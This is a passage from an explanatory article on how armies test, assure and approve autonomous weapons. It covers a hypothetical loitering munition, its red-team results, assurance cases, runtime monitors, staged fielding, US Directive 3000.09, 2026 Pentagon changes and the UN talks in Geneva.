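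They differ more over what to do. Scharre advises armies on managing the risk and calls for shared international rules. UNIDIR considers a ban or moratorium until those who want the weapons show they are safe, though it thinks the prospects are poor. Its other options are common technical standards or, at a minimum, using the UN talks in Geneva to discuss accidents. It also notes that safety competes with other aims. For example, a commander who wants radio silence for a surprise attack may give up the ability to monitor his own weapons.

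### What the flash crash can and cannot show

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program had sold a large holding in 20 minutes, when such a sale would normally take several hours. Other programs, which trade faster than people can react, then helped drive prices down. Scharre uses the crash as a warning about autonomous weapons and calls the military equivalent a "flash war". UNIDIR also uses the crash as a warning about these weapons, citing a 2015 interview with Sharkey.

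The crash is an imperfect example of harmless programs failing together, because the selling program was itself flawed in ignoring price and time. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre notes that other researchers found several causes.

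The comparison still works in some respects. Trading firms hide their programs from competitors, as armies hide theirs from adversaries, and the programs can do great damage before a person understands what is happening. Rivals can also exploit a program whose reactions they have learned.

The comparison with trading programs fails in other respects, not all of which make war look worse. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes about 17 minutes to reach a fight 50 kilometres away, which gives officers time to intervene unless the two sides' drones are already close together. Weapons also run out of ammunition. But trading programs interact with their competitors every working day, so their owners can study those interactions, whereas opposing weapons may meet for the first time in a crisis.

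Scharre says the most important difference is that markets have an outside authority that can stop trading. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic halts for shares whose prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of these halts were triggered on one day in August 2015. No outside authority can halt a war in the same way, and nobody can undo a missile strike as an exchange can cancel a trade.

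### How armies can prepare for software they have not seen

An army can hire separate teams to build enemy software without telling them how its own weapon works. In the border example, Blue would discover the danger as soon as one team built a drone that warned by jamming. If each team independently had a 30% chance of building one, five teams would give Blue an 83% chance of discovering the danger. The true figure would probably be lower, because engineers from the same country tend to share ideas about what a warning looks like.

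Public evidence falls far short of showing how opposing autonomous weapons react to each other, as two recent American events illustrate. The uncrewed boats that collided off California in 2025 were on the same side, and people chose the targets at Fort Irwin in July 2026.

Captured equipment is better evidence than an imitation. If the army recovers one of the smoke devices from a wrecked tank, it can fit the device to a target vehicle and fly the munition at it that week. But the enemy may have updated the device's software since, and armies capture most equipment after fighting has begun, so they would have little of it during a tense stand-off, when two patrols could start a war by accident.

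Limits on numbers and speed work without any knowledge of the enemy's program. If Blue never launches more than 20 drones without an officer's approval, Red's program stops at 30, even though Red hasn't changed it. Blue could also require a five-minute pause between responses. But a real attack might overwhelm 20 drones in less than five minutes.

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of uncrewed vehicle by what they may do after losing contact with their operators. The first may attack only targets a person has already approved, the second may also defend itself, and the third may attack anything that fits its target profile. The third has the most freedom to make mistakes when nobody can correct it.

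Rivals can also talk to each other, but they may not believe what they hear. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. A hotline to Washington existed, but as Scharre points out, the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

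An agreement made before a crisis would be more useful. Blue and Red could promise that neither would treat jamming or a targeting radar alone as an attack. Each could test its own drones against the promise without revealing any code, but would have to take the other side's compliance largely on trust.

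## Deciding whether to field the weapon, and under what limits

The army now has 299 clean sorties, a red-team report listing several successful tricks, and no way to test the munition against enemy software it has never seen. Somebody still has to decide whether to field the munition, and an assurance case can help. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written such arguments for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and the Department of Defense lists them among its recommended practices for autonomous systems.

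The author starts with one claim about a particular use and splits it into smaller claims that would together make it true. He keeps splitting until each claim can rest on a test, a proof or an inspection. A reviewer then asks how each claim could be false despite its evidence.

### A short case for the example munition

The main claim might read as follows.

> For the next six months, the risk to civilians and friendly troops is acceptable if the army launches the munition by day, in dry weather, over open farmland where intelligence has found at least 20 enemy armoured vehicles among no more than 1,000 vehicles in all.

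| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it might still be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When nobody tries to deceive the munition, fewer than 1 sortie in 100 ends in a wrongful engagement | 299 clean sorties, drawn at random from the operating envelope | Traffic and weather in the war may differ from those in the tests |
| 2. The munition attacks only inside its square | A proof about the planner, and flights with false positioning signals | The proof assumes that navigation has the position right |
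| 3. The strong attacker cannot make it dive on a lorry in more than 1 attempt in 10 (WEAKEST STEP) | Ten days of red-team attacks | The last pattern fooled the recogniser in 3 of 20 attempts |
| 4. Crews launch it only when the conditions hold | An operational test with ordinary soldiers | Crews under fire may take more chances |
| 5. The army will notice if any of these claims stops being true | A plan to film the area after each attack | Jamming, cloud or a shortage of drones may prevent the filming |

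The red team's results do not support claim 3. The army would need more flights to show that the planner rejects enough of the disguised lorries, and the strong attacker has more than ten days to prepare.

Reviewers can put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose they are 95% sure of each of the other four claims but only 60% sure of claim 3. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49%. Becoming 99% sure of each of the other four would raise this to only 58%, while becoming 80% sure of claim 3 would raise it to 65%, so the next month of testing should go to the red team. The percentages are judgements, and a false claim does not always lead to a disaster, but the calculation helps reviewers see where more evidence would be most useful.

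A badly written safety case can hide a danger. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. To guard against this, the army can ask a second team to look for flaws in the argument, as the red team does with the weapon.

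### Narrowing the operating envelope

The army can forbid use of the munition in the conditions where it performs worst. Suppose 10% of sorties pass over busy roads, and 6% of those end in a wrongful engagement, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.87%, which only just meets the claim. If the army forbids launches over busy roads, the rate falls to 0.3%.

An enemy can exploit this rule, like the 50-metre rule, by parking tanks beside busy roads, which also puts civilians at risk. The rule works only if the commander knows before launch that the roads will stay quiet, but a market may open or a column of refugees may arrive while the munition is in the air.

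The army can also narrow claim 3, the weakest, by shortening the period it covers. If the strong attacker needs three months with a captured copy of the software, the army could approve the munition for two months instead of six. This limit would fail if a spy had stolen the software before the first launch.

### A monitor that can overrule the software

Runtime assurance puts a simpler, trusted monitor beside the autonomous software and lets it take control when the weapon leaves set limits. The munition's monitor could make three checks every second:

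- whether the munition is far enough inside its square;
- whether the 30 minutes have run out;
- whether the position from the satellites agrees with an estimate from the munition's own motion sensors.

If any check fails, the monitor disarms the warhead and brings the munition down in an empty field.

The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the edge of the square. At 40 metres per second, the munition can travel up to 160 metres in the second between checks and the three seconds it takes to turn. If its estimated position may be off by 20 metres, it must turn back 180 metres from the edge, so it can search only about 93 of the square's 100 square kilometres.

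Engineers can examine a monitor this simple far more thoroughly than a neural network, but the monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It would need a second recogniser to tell a tank from a combine harvester, and that recogniser would make its own mistakes. Runtime assurance therefore strengthens claim 2 but does little to support claim 3.

Comparing the position from satellite signals with the one estimated from motion sensors helps against false signals. If an enemy shifts the satellite-derived position by 2 metres per second, the two estimates differ by 200 metres after 100 seconds. A tighter limit on the difference would detect the shift sooner, but motion sensors drift too, so the monitor would also cut short more sorties that nobody had interfered with.

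Breaking off an attack also has risks. A munition that lands intact may give the enemy a copy of its software, which turns a weak attacker into a strong one. The army could have the munition self-destruct on the ground, but that might kill a farmer.

### Fielding in stages

The gradual fielding that Regan and Davidovic recommend could have four stages for the munition.

| Stage | Who decides on each attack | Limit on use |
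|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator approves every target | Reusable drones only |
| 2 | An operator has 20 seconds to forbid the attack | 50 munitions |
| 3 | The software | 10 munitions a day, far from villages |
| 4 | The software | The whole operating envelope |

If engineers cannot explain a wrongful engagement, the army returns to the previous stage. In the second stage, operators who see 40 correct targets in a row may stop looking carefully. Testers can measure this by occasionally showing crews a false target in practice runs and counting how many they let through.

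How much harm a faulty munition does before the army stops using it depends heavily on monitoring. If the army notices half of the munition's wrongful engagements, it should expect two by the time it notices the first, and if it notices a tenth, it should expect ten. The failure rate affects how soon these engagements happen, but not how many the army should expect.

Limiting daily launches reduces the harm a weapon can do while the army investigates a reported failure. Suppose 5% of launches in combat end in a wrongful engagement and the army needs three days to confirm the first report. It should expect 15 more wrongful engagements in that time if it launches 100 munitions a day, but only one or two if it launches 10. A small first batch also limits the total if monitoring fails completely. At the same failure rate, a batch of 50 munitions would cause two or three wrongful engagements.

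Monitoring is easy to leave out of a plan. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage and may still add monitoring plans, but the Pentagon division that manages education on the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

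The red team should also keep testing after the munition is fielded, because the enemy can then study its wreckage and watch it fly. The team has advantages the enemy lacks, including the source code, the logs of every sortie and a list of old failures. When it finds a new weakness, the army can restrict the munition's use before a software update is ready. If the team learns that a certain farm machine with a tarpaulin draws attacks, headquarters can issue an order that afternoon forbidding launches over farms with such machines.

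### Whether war becomes the test

The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible. Critics can reply that the rest of the testing then happens in war, on people who never agreed to take part.

The same is true to some extent of every weapon, and of new medicines, whose rarest side effects appear only after millions of people have taken them. But patients choose to take a medicine and hope to benefit from it, and doctors report what goes wrong. The driver of a lorry under the munition has not chosen the risk, and the army may never record his death.

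The Pentagon plans to use combat results to help decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut. The two leaders of Project Agincourt, its effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote in October 2026 that these decisions would be based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They added that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper.

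Combat provides evidence that no test range can, but that evidence can lead an army to choose the wrong weapon. Suppose that in 100 sorties one version of the munition destroys 60 tanks and, by mistake, 1 lorry, while another destroys 70 tanks and 10 lorries. An army that counts only the tanks will buy more of the second. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when an army fields a weapon widely and keeps poor records of its mistakes. It is weaker when an army starts with 50 munitions and films the result of every attack, although even then a fault may be discovered only after it kills someone.

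### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack without further input from an operator, and it provides a way to approve them. The claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive is therefore misleading.

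The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which amounts to requiring adversarial testing. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence", so each programme has to argue for its own. A weapon that reduces risk by never attacking does not meet the requirement.

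The example munition would need a senior review because it searches for a general class of target. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", but a general class does not count as one. Three senior officials would have to approve the munition before formal development, and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

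Before fielding, the officials must verify that:

- the tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use;
- trained operators understand the weapon's limits and can switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

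Some weapons need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. These supervised systems are much the same kind of weapon as the Phalanx gun, which Sharkey accepts.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The department must still test the weapon and review its legality, but a waiver removes the senior officials' check that it has done both. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

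After initial operational testing, any change to the weapon needs further tests to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by its approval. Read literally, the condition on countermeasures could require a review even if the software had not changed, for example after the enemy learned to make lorries look like tanks.

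What counts as "substantially" is open to interpretation. If engineers retrain the recogniser every three weeks, each version may differ only slightly from the one before, yet the tenth may behave quite differently from the first. The directive compares a changed weapon with the version officials approved, so small updates should eventually trigger a new review. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy.

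### A revision with no public result

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of its last update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that.

No new version of the policy appears to have become public by early December 2026. One could still exist, since NDTV reported that the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge the policy only by the 2023 version.

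A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that an update with weaker safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also describes an enemy aim that the munition's threat model leaves out. A hostile state might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to US forces. Such an attack could be worth millions of dollars to the enemy even if it saved none of its tanks, so a red team should not dismiss a trick just because it brings no battlefield advantage.

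The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, Liang reports. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and give people a way to intervene, and require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber accidents. If the munition breaks off ten mistaken dives for each one it completes, the army can learn of a fault before anyone dies from it. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

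### Legal reviews and what they can examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, but by most estimates about 20 or fewer have a regular review procedure. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

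The treaty leaves the method to each state. Military lawyers or a defence ministry committee usually do the work, and they may consult engineers and doctors. No outside body checks their conclusions, and governments publish few of them. Foreign governments and citizens therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers who approved a munition had seen the red team's successful attacks.

Sharkey's view that autonomous weapons are almost impossible to review properly is right if a review must certify that the munition will behave lawfully in every attack. No lawyer can certify that. But lawyers generally read Article 36 as requiring a review of a weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier can murder a prisoner with it.

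The munition is harder to review than a rifle. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, and the law binds him directly, but the munition's software makes part of that choice. A reviewer must therefore examine the software's behaviour before anyone uses the munition, and depends on the testers for the evidence.

He could conclude that the tests support using the munition over farmland by day, for half an hour, provided that a commander first judges whether an attack in that square would be proportionate. He could not conclude the same about a weapon that roams a city for days in search of enemy fighters, because nobody could describe its expected use precisely enough to test it. Sharkey's claim is too strong for the munition but nearly right for the city weapon.

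A software update raises the question again, because the directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons. The lawyer has to learn from the engineers whether a retrained recogniser could change what the munition attacks. For counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon now generally expects a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be plenty of time for a jammer that resembles one already approved, but it would leave little time to question the results of 299 sorties and a red-team campaign.

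### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people who judge a weapon would not depend on those who want to buy it. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic operational tests of autonomous weapons. It also approves test plans for major programmes and for others it has chosen to oversee. A cheap munition might belong to neither group. The service that bought it would still have to test it, but with less outside scrutiny.

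In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous government workforce. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. But the Senate committee wants the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. A smaller office could concentrate on the most dangerous systems, but it would have fewer people to notice when a supposedly minor update changes how a weapon chooses its targets.

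Other parts of the Pentagon are taking on more testing. The National Law Review identifies the office in charge of Project Agincourt as the one to follow for developmental testing of autonomous systems, and a joint task force as the one to follow for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate's proposed robotics command would have its own authority to conduct operational tests. Testers who work beside the users learn quickly what soldiers need, but they may find it hard to recommend a delay because their own organisation wants to deploy the weapon.

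The new command also has a deadline of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability, set by a memo of 30 November 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. If a weapon central to the command's plans fails a test in summer 2027, its managers will have to choose between delaying to fix it and meeting the October deadline.

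### Weapons that change within weeks

Hegseth justifies the hurry by pointing to the speed of modern war. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he thinks Ukraine shows the need for a system that can adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. In Ukraine, drone makers and the units that jam their drones often respond to each other's changes within weeks.

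Suppose new enemy disguises force engineers to retrain the munition's recogniser every three weeks. At 30 sorties a day, the 299 test sorties take ten days. If the analysis and legal review take another ten, the army can use each version for only one day before it needs the next.

The army could accept weaker evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of sorties end in a wrongful engagement takes only 59 sorties without one, or two days of flying, but civilians would bear the extra risk. Alternatively, whenever the software changes, the army could return to the first stage of fielding, in which operators approve every target, while testers fly the new version elsewhere. The weapon would stay in use but lose its autonomy for three weeks. This works only if the data link survives. An army that wanted autonomy because of jamming would have to choose between launching an old version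 with a known weakness, launching a new one with little test evidence, and keeping the weapon on the ground.

### When delay costs lives

Soldiers may die while a useful weapon waits for approval. The Pentagon applied this argument to counter-drone systems in a 28 September 2026 memo. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and to reuse test results from elsewhere in the government. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth reissued the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

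These rules make sense for a base that currently has no defence against drones. They also push officials towards approval, because a refusal brings extra paperwork and attention from senior officials. The memo does not cover weapons like the example munition, for which this trade-off may be different.

Whether an army should delay a weapon for more tests depends partly on how likely the weapon is to have a hidden fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose the munition would save the lives of 10 soldiers a month and the army is considering three more months of tests. During the delay, 30 soldiers would die whom the munition would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 civilians before the army withdrew the weapon, and that the tests have an 80% chance of finding such a fault. The tests would then save 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16, civilian lives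 on average, so the army would save more lives by fielding the munition now. If the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would save more lives only if the chance of a fault were above 37.5%.

The result changes when the army counts what it could already send during the wait, a similar drone whose operator approves each attack. If the munition would save only 2 more soldiers a month than that drone, 6 more soldiers would die during the wait, and the tests are worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 7.5%. The Straits Times reports that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. This is strong evidence for the value of drones but much weaker evidence for the value of autonomy, because people still choose most of the targets.

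The estimate of lives saved also needs testing. A manufacturer who says that delay kills soldiers assumes the munition works, and the exercises at Fort Irwin showed that a drone can perform poorly in desert heat. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although the risk of a hidden fault falls mainly on civilians who have no say in the decision. Staged fielding avoids some of this conflict, because the army can send the first 50 munitions where its soldiers most need them and few civilians remain, while testing continues.

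### The Geneva mandate and the Red Cross

Each government still sets its own standard for fielding autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, held a review conference in Geneva. After more than ten years of discussion, they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, Anews reports. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of the year. A group of government experts will draft the instrument's text and recommend what legal force it should have.

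Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a resolution that a General Assembly committee had approved the month before.

The experts have little agreed text on testing to build on. In 2019, states meeting in Geneva endorsed principles under which risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons. The principles do not cover how strong an enemy the testers should assume, how rarely the weapon must fail or who should see the results. An instrument could copy the American requirements for tests against adaptive enemies and for new tests after changes. But without an agreed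 way to judge "sufficient confidence", two states could sign the same text and demand very different evidence.

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Like Moyes, it objects that a commander cannot judge the likely harm to civilians without knowing what will set the weapon off. An attack whose effects the commander cannot limit may also be indiscriminate, even if it happens to hit a military target.

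Such a prohibition would make test results part of a state's legal defence. The army could use them to show that the example munition stays inside its square, attacks within 30 minutes and rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. A critic could answer that the commander still does not know which vehicle it will strike, and that the results do not cover new enemy disguises. Whether the munition was legal would then depend on how much predictability the prohibition required. A state would have a much weaker defence for a weapon that kept learning after launch.

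The experts' two years end in late 2028. If the Pentagon keeps to its timetable, the Autonomous Warfare Command will have been operating for about a year by then.
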